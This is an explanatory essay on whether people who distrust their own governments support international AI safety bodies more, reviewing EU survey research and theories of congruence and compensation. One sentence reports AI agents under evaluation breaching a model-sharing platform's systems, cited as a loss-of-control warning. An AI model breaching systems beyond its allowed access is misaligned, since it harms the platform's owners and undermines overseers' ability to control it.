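# Do international AI safety institutions gain legitimacy where national governments are distrusted?

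## International AI safety bodies and the meaning of legitimacy

International AI safety institutions are bodies through which governments jointly study, test or regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The main ones formed after November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Most publish research or advice, but the AI Office of the European Union (EU) can fine companies.

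Nobody yet knows how widely the public will accept international AI safety bodies, and research on older international institutions has reached conflicting results. Political scientists have studied attitudes to the EU and the United Nations (UN) for decades. Some find that trust in national and international institutions rises and falls together, a pattern called congruence. Others find compensation, in which people with little trust in their national institutions support international ones more strongly as a substitute.

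A pollster might ask a nurse in Bulgaria who thinks her government is corrupt whether an international body should oversee the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. She might say yes because she would rather have almost anyone but her government do it. She might say no because she has learnt to expect little of public authorities and sees no reason why a more distant one should be better. Political scientists have proposed several explanations for how she decides. She may follow parties and leaders she knows, judge the unfamiliar body by her opinion of her own government, or compare it with what her government could offer. Her answer also depends heavily on what she thinks "an international body" means.

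### Legitimacy as a belief

The political scientists Dellmuth and Tallberg, in *Legitimacy Politics*, define legitimacy as the belief that an institution exercises its authority appropriately. By this definition, an institution has legitimacy among a group of people if most of them think it makes its decisions properly, even if a philosopher who read its statutes would disagree.

Legitimacy can mean that people believe a body deserves support, but philosophers and lawyers often use the word to mean that the body actually deserves it. A careful, honest panel of experts may deserve support even though few people believe it does, because hardly anyone has heard of it or because a popular politician has called it a front for foreign interests. The public may also keep believing in a regulator for years after it has quietly fallen under the influence of the firms it supervises. Surveys and experiments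 can measure only what people believe.

Diplomats tend to mix the two senses of legitimacy. When the UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI in February 2026, the speaker for the EU called the panel's excellence and independence essential to its legitimacy, and the British representative made much the same point about trust, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Neither specified who would have to see the panel as legitimate or trust it. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, is more exact in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), where he describes "political legitimacy" as something that governments confer on bodies they find responsive and representative. This legitimacy also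 depends on belief, but the belief is held by ministers. A panel could have it in full and still mean nothing to ordinary citizens, and if they think their ministers are corrupt, the ministers' approval may even count against the panel.

Dellmuth and Tallberg argue that popular legitimacy helps international organisations (formal bodies that several states set up) to stay relevant, win support for ambitious policies and get states to comply with rules. Their examples are mostly European, such as voters in several countries rejecting new EU treaties and British voters choosing to leave the EU in 2016. Popular legitimacy presumably helps most where citizens vote and governments listen. Both may work poorly under a corrupt government, so the nurse could believe strongly in an AI body and still have little effect on what Bulgaria does about it.

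Pollsters rarely ask directly about legitimacy. They ask how much confidence people have in the UN, or whether they tend to trust the EU, and researchers treat the answers as a sign of whether people consider the institution legitimate. Trust is an imperfect measure of legitimacy because it is partly a forecast about competence and good faith, whereas legitimacy concerns the proper use of authority. Someone may think that the EU has every right to regulate AI but expect it to do so badly, and so report low trust in a body she regards as legitimate. Or she may trust a group of scientists to tell the truth but would object strongly if they started giving orders.

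Trust also changes with recent events. In the 1960s and 1970s, the political scientist David Easton distinguished between support that depends on an institution's recent performance and a more durable attachment that survives unwelcome decisions. Legitimacy is closer to the second, but a single survey question about confidence picks up both.

Two further difficulties matter especially for AI. The first is that people know little about the institutions. Dellmuth and Tallberg assume that citizens usually lack the information to form independent opinions about international organisations, and these organisations are decades old. Someone who reports trust in a UN panel founded last year is probably reporting what she thinks of the UN, or of scientists. The second is that people differ in how they answer questions about trust. Some give every institution low marks, while others give them all high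 marks. That alone will make trust in the national government correlate with trust in an international body across individuals, so some of the congruence that surveys find may come from the way people fill in questionnaires.

A question about whether an international body *should* regulate AI measures support for a kind of institution, often one that does not exist. A person can want a strong global regulator and think poorly of every current candidate. Trust and confidence questions remain the standard measure because pollsters have asked them in many countries over many years, and they have not asked any better question as widely or for as long.

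### Bodies that test and advise

The network of national AI institutes is the most technical of the existing bodies. An AI safety or security institute is typically a government-backed team that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. Governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. In December 2025 its members dropped "safety" from the title, and it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. The ten members in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. (UK AISI is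 Britain's AI Security Institute.)

The members are government institutes or offices. The network has no independent board above them, and it cannot enter a laboratory, issue a binding rule or fine anyone. It produces shared testing methods. Its first guidance document, which members completed around a 2026 meeting in Seoul, advises outside testers on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, and bringing out a model's full capabilities. Any pressure on a company has to come from a member's own government. Members are also open about representing national interests. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American institute, promised to continue advocating "for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

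Outsiders can check only part of this work. The Canadian institute has argued for as much transparency as possible while holding back sensitive details, such as test data on chemical or biological weapons. This is sensible, but ordinary citizens must then take some of the testing on trust, which means trusting the governments behind it. Many people's governments do not belong to the network, which has one African member, Kenya, and none from Latin America. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, points out that AI governance is concentrated in the Global North while people elsewhere use systems whose standards they had little part in setting.

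The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws on a much wider range of countries. The General Assembly resolution that created it, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), has the Secretary-General hold an open call and recommend forty people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. They serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not join. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained and objected to a Russian nominee who, its delegate alleged, managed a leading state-owned bank.

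Governments therefore help choose the members, but they do not approve what the members write. Oweke describes a dispute over how much influence governments should have. Developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the Panel's administration and more say in nominating experts, while the Global North opposed any channel for government influence. Governments review the drafts of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and approve its summaries for policymakers, but the AI Panel has no such step, and the UN does not review its findings either. The Panel's independence from companies is less secure. By Oweke's count, four of its forty members have primary posts at large US technology firms.

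The Panel can publish its findings but cannot enforce them. Its mandate is to synthesise existing research on non-military AI in reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the resolution gives it no right to demand documents or test models. When its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, co-chair Yoshua Bengio warned that science cannot currently guarantee against catastrophic harm from AI, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September, the Panel examined an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at the American company OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concluded that halting the incident gave no assurance that humans could reliably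 control such agents, but the Panel had no power to make OpenAI change anything. The Panel's future also depends on governments, since the General Assembly may decide in 2027 whether it continues.

The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days. The President of the General Assembly picks two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. In 2026 they were the UN ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The first session, in Geneva in July, drew delegations from 163 countries. It produced a summary of the discussion, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. The UN describes the Dialogue as neither a regulatory nor an enforcement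 body. Companies and campaigners attend, but it is mainly a place for governments to talk.

The International AI Safety Report is easy to confuse with the UN Panel, partly because Bengio leads both. The report grew out of the Bletchley summit. The British government appointed Bengio as chair, and the UK's institute provides the secretariat. More than a hundred experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and an advisory panel nominated by some thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) commented on it. The writers decide what goes in. Like the UN Panel, they summarise published evidence and have no authority over anyone.

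### A treaty without inspectors

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI, which it opened for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty obliges states to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But it excludes national defence, states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use. For private companies, each state may either apply the treaty's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures".

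The treaty was not yet in force in the autumn of 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts only towards the total of five, because the EU is not a member state.

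Even in force, the treaty would leave enforcement to each party. Each must name one or more independent bodies to oversee its own compliance, and must report within two years, and periodically after that, on what it has done. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, which the Council of Europe describes as made up of official representatives of the same states. The Conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. The treaty also creates no court of its own where citizens could bring complaints. If the nurse distrusts her government, that government would still choose the body overseeing its compliance, write the report and send the delegate who discusses it.

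### The one supranational regulator

A supranational body is an institution above the state that can make decisions binding on its members. Among AI bodies, only the EU's AI Office fits this definition, as part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission recruits the Office's staff. National governments propose the commissioners who lead the Commission, one from each country, and the European Parliament votes on them as a group.

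Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. It can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and demand corrective measures. The law firm briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (Wilson Sonsini, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An implementing regulation from the European Commission covers how companies must grant access to their models and how independent experts may carry out evaluations on the Commission's behalf. Brussels handles all of this enforcement without going through the Bulgarian government.

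It is harder to predict how aggressively the EU AI Office will use its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* uses the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a precedent. Under that law, the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months and against several other companies later, but the early cases led to no fines in the first year. This suggests the Commission is willing to investigate quickly but slow to impose penalties.

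The Office also has direct power only over general-purpose models. National authorities enforce the rules for other AI systems, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. If the nurse's hospital buys software that decides which emergency patients to see first, a Bulgarian authority will supervise that software. The Hellenic Copyright Organization, a Greek public body, notes that effective enforcement requires member states to designate these authorities properly and give them adequate resources. The rules for "high-risk" systems, which include such software, will apply only from 2027 and 2028. The most powerful international AI body therefore shares enforcement with national governments, and the oversight closest to the nurse's work depends on the state she distrusts.

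### Proposals for an agency with inspectors

None of these bodies works like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, though many people imagine international oversight of AI that way. In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the most advanced AI efforts would probably need a similar international authority, able to inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke favourably of the idea the following month and then convened an expert group. Its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed the scientific panel and the dialogue that now exist, but left an agency with powers of verification and enforcement for states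 to consider if the risks grew more serious.

The proposals differ in how much they would bypass national governments. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an organisation that would certify whole countries and leave the licensing of companies to national regulators. Other states would refuse to trade in AI products with countries that lacked a certificate. A corrupt government would face outside pressure under this design, but it would still regulate its own companies. An agency modelled on the IAEA would also have limited independence from governments. The IAEA's inspectors enter under agreements that the state has signed, and the state can object to particular inspectors. The agency reports violations to the UN Security Council because it cannot impose penalties itself.

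The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, opposes even arrangements weaker than an inspection agency. After the vote on the UN Panel, the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, quoted an American official refusing to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. Without American consent, an inspection agency would have no access to most of the laboratories it was meant to inspect.

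### Whether any of them could stand in for a government

Compensation works only if the nurse sees the international body as different from the government she distrusts, and as able to do some of the work that government would otherwise do badly. The existing bodies seldom meet both conditions. The UN Panel is fairly separate from any single government but has no power to protect her. The treaty would create real obligations, but the government she distrusts would be responsible for carrying them out. The AI Office comes closest to meeting both conditions, at least for large models. A Paraguayan who distrusts her politicians as much has fewer international bodies to rely on, because Paraguay has not signed the treaty, does not belong to the network, and voted against the Panel.

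This gives some reason to expect compensation to be weaker for AI than for the EU in general, which citizens of badly governed member states associate with money, courts and rules that their governments did not write. The expectation holds only for people who know how the bodies work. Legitimacy is a belief, so the nurse's answer will depend on what she thinks about the body's appointments and powers. She may support it strongly because she wrongly believes it has inspectors. Or she may remember that her own government chose Bulgaria's commissioner in Brussels, and conclude that the AI Office is no better than that government.

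## Why distrust at home could raise or lower support for bodies abroad

Living under a corrupt ministry could make the nurse more or less favourable to the AI Office, and political scientists have proposed reasons for both. Most of them were trying to explain why people support European integration, meaning the transfer of powers from national governments to common European institutions. They had decades of data, because the Eurobarometer, the EU's own opinion survey, has asked people in almost every year since 1973 whether their country's membership is a good thing. Only some of their reasoning applies well to the oversight of AI.

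### Judging the unfamiliar by the familiar

The proxy hypothesis holds that people who know little about a distant body judge it by what they think of their own government. The political scientist Christopher Anderson argued for it in a 1998 article, *When in Doubt, Use Proxies*. For example, a Bulgarian woman who votes and follows the news at home may have only a hazy idea of how the EU works. According to the hypothesis, if she thinks the ministers in Sofia are corrupt, she will assume that officials in Brussels are too.

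*Calculation, Community and Cues* (Hooghe and Marks, 2005), which reviews and re-tests the main theories, reports that Anderson compared opinions of EU membership with three domestic attitudes: satisfaction with national democracy, support for the government of the day, and having voted for an established party. He also accounted for how people rated their own finances and the national economy. His model explained between 9 and 20 per cent of the variation in opinions of membership, depending on the country, leaving most of it unexplained.

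A person's three attitudes can differ. A Bulgarian who backs the opposition may despise the government and still think the country's democracy works tolerably. If people judge the EU by their opinion of the current government, government and opposition supporters should swap views of the EU when the opposition wins an election. If they judge it by their opinion of the whole political system, a change of government should matter much less. In a country where voters have watched several governments steal, distrust has probably spread to the system, and an election will not easily remove it.

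A person can also extend distrust of her government to an international body because she knows a good deal, as the nurse would if she held her government's choice of commissioner against the AI Office. She would not be using her government as a proxy, since she would be judging the EU by a fact about the EU. In that case well-informed people would be the ones who transfer their distrust, whereas Anderson's argument points to people who lack information. Richard Lau and David Redlawsk, who study how voters decide, cast doubt on how much ignorance matters. They reported in 2001 that nearly everyone uses mental shortcuts and that politically sophisticated people use them to better effect.

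### Following parties and leaders

According to the cueing hypothesis, people form views of a distant body by following signals from parties, leaders and other actors they know. Hooghe and Marks assume that people's values and interests shape their opinion on a subject only when something brings them to mind. They cite a Dutch experiment in which people prompted to think about their national identity were much more likely to oppose immigration than people prompted to think about their personal identity. Few people think much about the EU unprompted, so their opinion depends on who raises the subject, usually a political party, and what that party connects it with.

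Hooghe and Marks therefore expected voters to lean towards their own party's position on Europe, and open disagreement among parties and leaders to lower support overall by disturbing consent that people had given without much thought. They tested this on 7,641 people surveyed in the autumn of 2000. With other factors held constant, average support for integration on a 100-point scale was 60.8 in Sweden, which had the most divided elite, and 76.1 in Spain, which had the least divided. Division had the most effect on people who described themselves only by their nationality and not also as European.

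It is less clear that elites lead public opinion. Hooghe and Marks assume they do, but acknowledge that other researchers disagree. Parties also adjust to their voters, so divisions among elites may partly reflect existing divisions among the public.

Dellmuth and Tallberg extend the idea from the EU to international organisations in general, and add government officials, civil society groups and the organisations' own staff to the people who might send signals. The wider range of sources is useful for AI, since few political parties outside the largest countries have said anything about the UN's scientific panel. A Bulgarian who knows of the panel may well have heard of it from a scientist or a journalist.

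Under cueing, whether trust in the government raises or lowers support for an international body depends on what the government says, whereas the proxy hypothesis implies that trust and support rise together. The American government opposes international authority over AI, so Americans who trust the administration and listen to it should support such bodies less than Americans who distrust it. This pattern would look exactly like compensation, but people would be following leaders they like or reacting against leaders they dislike, not looking for a substitute for a bad government. If the administration endorsed a global agency, the pattern should reverse even if nobody's trust in Washington had changed.

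### The two meanings of "cue"

Some political scientists use the word "cue" for more than signals that somebody sends. Hooghe and Marks discuss Anderson's proxies under the heading of political cues, together with research on the quality of national government. Henjak, Tóka and Sanders (2012), in *Support for European Integration*, use the term for influences in both directions. In "transfer cueing", people carry a good or bad opinion of national institutions over to the EU. In "substitution cueing", a bad opinion of national institutions leads them to think better of the EU. Both can happen without any party or leader saying anything about Europe. Transfer cueing is the same as the proxy hypothesis, and substitution cueing is close to benchmarking.

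A researcher could test the cueing hypothesis against the proxy hypothesis if the leader of a Bulgarian party suddenly attacked the AI Office while trust in the government stayed the same. That party's voters would turn against the Office under the cueing hypothesis but would have no reason to under the proxy hypothesis.

### When handing power upwards costs little

A voter who thinks badly of national institutions may support European integration for that reason. *The Political Basis of Support for European Integration* (Sánchez-Cuenca, 2000) bases this claim on opportunity cost, the value of what people give up when they choose something else. Suppose two people both rate the EU's institutions at 5 out of 10. One rates her national institutions at 8, so moving a power to Brussels means giving up a good regulator for a middling one. The other rates his at 2, so he loses very little by the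 same move and should support it more.

In Sánchez-Cuenca's model, a person's support for European integration rises with their opinion of supranational institutions and falls with their opinion of national ones. He illustrates this by showing that support is higher in countries with more corruption and less developed welfare states, then tests the model on individuals with a Eurobarometer survey.

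Trondal and Proszowska (2025), in *Political trust*, associate compensation with a zero-sum view of government, in which people who trust one level tend to distrust another. Sánchez-Cuenca's version is less demanding because voters need not trust either level. They can think poorly of both and still prefer the one they consider less bad.

The argument assumes that power actually leaves the national government, which the AI Act does not ensure for the software in the nurse's hospital. She would lose little from such a transfer but also gain little.

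### Comparing membership with the alternative

Catherine de Vries, a Dutch political scientist, developed this kind of comparison into a general theory of opinion about the EU. Under the benchmarking hypothesis, people judge an international body by comparing it with what their own state offers or could offer without it. For the EU, the comparison is between staying a member and leaving. De Vries gives the 2016 British referendum campaign as an example in *Euroscepticism is here to stay*. Both sides made claims about what Britain would be like outside the EU. Leave promised £350 million a week for the health service, and Remain warned that each household would be £4,300 worse off.

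Kovář (2021), in a review also titled *Euroscepticism and the Future of European Integration*, explains that De Vries separates two kinds of benefit. Regime benefits concern rules and procedures, such as whether officials decide fairly and are accountable. Policy benefits concern the public policies that each level of government provides. People who prefer the EU on both are loyal supporters, and people who prefer their own state on both are exit sceptics. Policy sceptics prefer only their own state's policies, while regime sceptics prefer only its rules and procedures.

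The distinction is useful for AI because the answers may differ. The nurse could think that the Commission hires and decides more honestly than her ministry, but that its AI rules are too weak, or too burdensome for a small hospital. She would then be a policy sceptic on AI, and her answer to a question about whether she trusts the AI Office would not show which of these opinions she had in mind.

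De Vries (2018), in *Euroscepticism and the Future of European Integration*, calls scepticism about the EU a "luxury good". People in a prosperous, well-run country tend to credit their national government and conclude that the country could manage alone, so they see leaving as a real option and feel freer to be sceptical. De Vries finds scepticism more common in countries that do better than the EU average on economic performance and quality of government, and among people who think their country is doing better than most of the EU. Kovář points out that she measures the economy by whether unemployment is above or below the EU average, and wonders whether the results would hold with another measure.

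The theory explains scepticism in well-governed countries more directly than enthusiasm in badly governed ones. In a corrupt country, many people may support EU membership because they see no workable alternative, even if they have a low opinion of the EU.

Benchmarking is also harder for people than using a proxy, because they need some idea of how the international body performs, how their own state performs, and what would happen without the international body. De Vries acknowledges in *On how Brexit solidified support for the EU* that people normally find this very difficult. The British vote to leave gave them an example, and support for membership in the other EU countries was higher a few months later. No country has withdrawn from an international AI regulator, so people have no comparable example for AI.

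People could still compare an international body with a national regulator, but small, well-governed countries may not fit the pattern that de Vries finds for the EU. Danes may believe that Denmark could run its own schools and courts well outside the EU, but doubt that Denmark alone could make an American AI company hand over a model for testing. Good government at home would then give them a weaker exit option on AI than on most other subjects. If so, the difference in support between well-governed and badly governed countries should be smaller for AI than for the EU as a whole.

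In the same chapter on Brexit, de Vries uses the political scientist Kees van Kersbergen's idea of double allegiance, which suggests that people in badly governed countries may support the EU less. In his account, people are loyal first to their own state, and they support the EU to the extent that membership helps national leaders provide security and well-being. Someone who thinks her leaders would waste that help has less reason to support the EU. Similarly, if the nurse expects her government to ignore the testing methods that the network of national AI institutes produces, she has no reason to value the network.

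### Trusting people in general

Trust in the national government and trust in an international body could also rise and fall together without either affecting the other, because both may depend on social trust, a person's general tendency to trust other people. Surveys usually measure social trust by asking whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful in dealing with them.

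People's trust in strangers probably shapes their trust in both civil servants at home and delegates in Geneva. If the nurse expects most people to cheat, she might distrust her ministry, the AI Office and the UN Panel for that same reason. A survey would record congruence, even though she had neither followed a party's cue nor used the ministry as a proxy.

Researchers trace social trust partly to personality and early life, and partly to the society around a person, including whether its officials are impartial. Decades of corruption at home may therefore wear down people's trust in one another, and with it their trust in institutions everywhere, including international ones. Social trust can also act through people's views of their government, if a trusting person thinks well of her government for that reason and then uses it as a proxy for judging the international body. Survey evidence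 gives some support to social trust as an explanation of why some individuals trust international bodies more than others do.

Social trust does less well at explaining why support differs between countries. Hooghe and Marks found average support for European integration more than 25 points lower in the Scandinavian member states than in France and southern Europe, even though Scandinavians are among the most trusting people in the world. Something must have outweighed the effect of social trust there, possibly benchmarking, a divided elite, or both.

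### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations can all be partly true at once, but they lead to different expectations. The table shows these in their simplest form.

| Explanation | Within one country, people who trust their government more | Countries where people trust the government more | Who should show the pattern most | Effect of a domestic scandal on support for the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
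| Proxy | support the body more | support it more | people who know little about the body | support falls |
| Cueing | support it more if the government backs it, less if the government attacks it | could go either way; support is lower where elites disagree | people attached to a party who hear what it says | depends on what parties then say about the body |
| Benchmarking | support it less, if they think equally well of the body itself | support it less | people who know enough to compare | support rises |
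| Social trust | support it more | support it more, if their people also trust one another more | no difference by knowledge | little change in the short run |

Some of these entries depend on conditions that may not hold. If people use trust in their own government as a proxy, trust at home and support for international bodies will rise together across countries only if people everywhere use the proxy in roughly the same way and no other difference between countries hides the pattern. Under benchmarking, a national scandal raises support for the international body only if that body does not share the blame. If Bulgarian officials stole European money for years and Brussels failed to notice, the affair would discredit both.

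Under cueing, a scandal may discredit the parties that voters take their views from. If a governing party has always championed the EU and its leader goes to prison, its voters may stop listening to it on Europe and everything else, and a rival party can link the EU to the leader. Support for the EU would then fall, as the proxy hypothesis also implies, but only because of the positions the parties already held on the EU.

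In Sánchez-Cuenca's study, voters who rate national institutions lower support integration more, but only when compared with voters who have the same opinion of supranational institutions. In practice the two opinions tend to go together, because people judge supranational institutions by their national ones, because social trust affects both opinions, or for both reasons. A simple comparison of trustful and distrustful citizens therefore mixes influences that work in opposite directions. For example, De Vries's Brexit chapter reports an August 2016 survey in which people with a low opinion of their national politicians were less likely to say they would vote to remain in the EU. This doesn't contradict her theory, which is about whether people think their country could do well on its own. Someone can think Sweden is richer and better run than most of Europe while disliking Swedish politicians.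 But the finding shows that distrust of politicians by itself does not reliably make people want the EU.

### A worked example with two countries

The table's columns for people and for countries can have opposite signs, which has caused much confusion. For example, on a scale from 0 to 10, average trust in an imaginary clean country A might be 7 in the government and 4.5 in an international body. In an imaginary corrupt country B, it might be 3 in the government and 5.5 in the body. Within each country, people who trust the government one point more might trust the body 0.4 points more on average.

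A person's expected trust in the body is then her country's average trust in the body, plus 0.4 times the difference between her own trust in the government and her country's average trust in the government. Someone in B whose trust in the government is 1 is two points below B's average, so her expected trust in the body is 5.5 − 0.8 = 4.7. The table gives the same calculation for three people in each country. The last column is the trust gap, which is trust in the body minus trust in the government.

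| Person | Trust in the government | Trust in the body | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, distrustful | 5 | 3.7 | −1.3 |
| A, average | 7 | 4.5 | −2.5 |
| A, trustful | 9 | 5.3 | −3.7 |
| B, distrustful | 1 | 4.7 | +3.7 |
| B, average | 3 | 5.5 | +2.5 |
| B, trustful | 5 | 6.3 | +1.3 |

The distrustful person in B trusts the body less than her neighbours do, even though people in B trust it one point more on average than people in A. Comparing people within either country gives a slope of +0.4, while comparing the two country averages gives (4.5 − 5.5) / (7 − 3) = −0.25. A researcher who pooled all six people without regard to country would get a slope of 0.01 and might report that the two kinds of trust were unrelated.

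Muñoz, Torcal and Bonet (2011), in *Institutional trust and multilevel government in the European Union*, found that trust in national institutions and trust in European ones were positively related across individuals but negatively related across countries.

The distrustful person in B lowers B's average trust in the international body, so the high average is not a sign that distrustful people turn to that body. B's average is higher than A's because everyone in B trusts the body more than a person in A with the same opinion of the government would. For example, the trustful person in B and the distrustful person in A both rate their government at 5, but they rate the body at 6.3 and 3.7. Whatever explains that 2.6-point difference applies to trustful people in B as much as to distrustful ones.

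Benchmarking might explain why support for the outside body is higher in B than in A. Even people in B who like their government may know that its courts are slow and its tenders are rigged, and may value an outside body for that reason. Money might equally explain the difference. With other factors held constant, Hooghe and Marks estimated support for integration at 81.5 in Greece, which received a great deal from the EU budget, and at 66.3 in Germany, which paid in. Another possible explanation is that B's politicians all favour the body while A's disagree about it. A comparison of averages cannot separate these explanations, and the EU has only 27 member states to compare.

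The ecological fallacy is inferring what individuals do from group averages. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic example in 1950. American states with more immigrants had higher literacy, even though immigrants were less likely than other Americans to be literate. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was already high. Inferring how individuals view the EU from national averages for corruption and EU support can lead to the same mistake, which is harder to notice because the conclusion sounds plausible.

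It would also be a mistake to conclude from the slope of +0.4 within B that its corruption does not help the international body, because the comparison with A leaves open that it does. For the EU, Hooghe and Marks attribute 76.6 per cent of the variation in support for integration to differences between individuals, 9.1 per cent to parties and 14.3 per cent to countries. A strong pattern between countries can therefore be of little use in predicting which people in a given town support the EU.

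Neither slope is enough to predict how trust in the body changes when a government gets worse. A bribery scandal might lower average trust in B's government from 3 to 2. If the 0.4 comes entirely from people using the government as a proxy, average trust in the body should fall from 5.5 to 5.1. If it comes entirely from social trust, trust in the body should stay at about 5.5, because a scandal does not quickly change how people feel about strangers. If benchmarking explains the whole difference between A and B and works the same way over time, trust in the body should rise to 5.75. To find out which happens, researchers need to survey people before and after such a scandal. *Congruence, national context and trust in European institutions* (2019) takes a similar approach to corruption and the financial crisis in Spain, using a panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly.

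The wording of a question can also change which pattern a survey finds. If a pollster asks the six people how much they trust the body, the distrustful person in B gives a lower answer than her trustful neighbour. If the pollster asks whether a power should move from the government to the body, Sánchez-Cuenca's reasoning implies that her trust in the government also matters. Suppose that support for the transfer equals trust in the body minus a weight times trust in the government. The distrustful person then scores 4.7 minus the weight, and the trustful one scores 6.3 minus five times the weight, so the distrustful person supports the transfer more whenever the weight is above 0.4.

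If the pollster asks whether the government or the international body should regulate AI, all three people in B would choose the international body, the distrustful one by the widest margin, and all three in A would choose their government. The answers would look like strong compensation, even though nobody's trust had changed since the first question. The nurse can report less confidence in the AI Office than her colleagues do and still want it to take over from the ministry more than they do.

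## Surveys of trust in the European Union

Most of the evidence for compensation comes from two long-running surveys that ask people across the EU the same questions. The Eurobarometer asks whether people tend to trust or tend not to trust the EU, their government and several other institutions. The European Social Survey, which academic institutes run every two years, asks people to rate their trust from 0 (no trust) to 10 (complete trust). It covers both the national parliament and the European Parliament, so researchers can compare trust in two elected bodies that do similar work at different levels.

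### Different answers for people and for countries

Muñoz and colleagues used the European Social Survey, with data from 2004 to 2008, to find out why some political scientists had reported congruence and others compensation. They suspected that both groups were right, one about people and the other about countries, so they needed a model that keeps the two comparisons apart. In simplified form it has two lines:

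Trust in the European Parliament = the country's starting level + *b* × the person's trust in national institutions + other personal characteristics

The country's starting level = *c* + *d* × the quality and reputation of its institutions + other features of the country

The first line applies to each person and the second to each country. The number *b* is the effect of one more point of trust at home on a person's trust in the European Parliament. The number *d* is the effect of better national institutions on that trust for everyone in the country.

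Muñoz and colleagues found that people who trust their national institutions more also tend to trust the European Parliament more, and that national trust was the strongest predictor in their analysis. But someone who lives in a country with clean, efficient and well-regarded institutions tends to trust the European Parliament less than a similar person in a country without them.

In *La confiança en les institucions estatals i europees, a prova* (2012), an article for general readers in UABDivulga, a research magazine of the Autonomous University of Barcelona, Muñoz attributes the positive link to a general tendency to trust institutions and to people using their own state as a proxy. He attributes the negative link to benchmarking. His data do not show how much each of the three contributes.

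Tens of thousands of people contribute to *b*, but only 22 countries contribute to *d*. With 22 cases, a correlation must reach about 0.42 to pass the usual test of significance, and a few unusual countries can push it above or below that threshold.

A larger problem is that Europe's more corrupt countries have more in common than money from the EU budget. Most are also poorer, and many joined in 2004 or later after decades of communist rule. Any of these could raise trust in the European Parliament without anyone comparing it with the national one. Muñoz reports that the results hold in other versions of the model and with other survey data, so an oddity in one questionnaire is unlikely to explain them. But surveying the same countries again adds respondents without adding countries.

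### How closely trust in the EU follows trust at home

People may trust the EU because they think it does its job and listens to them, because they feel European, or because they trust their own country's institutions. *In Europe we trust?* (Harteveld, van der Meer and De Vries, 2013) compares these three explanations using a Eurobarometer survey from the summer of 2009, with about 1,000 people in most countries. To put them on a common scale, it estimates how much trust in the EU changes when each factor rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread around their average.

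Harteveld and colleagues found that trust in national institutions mattered most for trust in the EU. They combined trust in the courts, political parties, government and parliament into one score, and a rise of one standard deviation in that score multiplied the odds of trusting the EU (the chance of trusting it divided by the chance of not trusting it) by 3.2. A better opinion of the EU's performance and responsiveness multiplied the odds by about 2.6. Identity multiplied them by only about 1.45, nearly all of it due to feeling European, and a strong national identity hardly lowered trust in the EU.

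For someone with an even chance of trusting the EU, one standard deviation more trust in national institutions raises that chance to about 76 per cent, and one standard deviation less cuts it to about 24 per cent. Harteveld and colleagues put the gap between typical low-trust and high-trust citizens at 50 percentage points.

The questionnaire may have produced part of this gap. Interviewers read out the EU and the national institutions in a single list, and a person who answers "tend to trust" four times may say it a fifth time out of habit. Harteveld and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different question about trust in the EU, from another part of the interview, and found a link of similar strength. The list is therefore unlikely to explain the link, but the link could still come from people who give generous answers throughout the interview.

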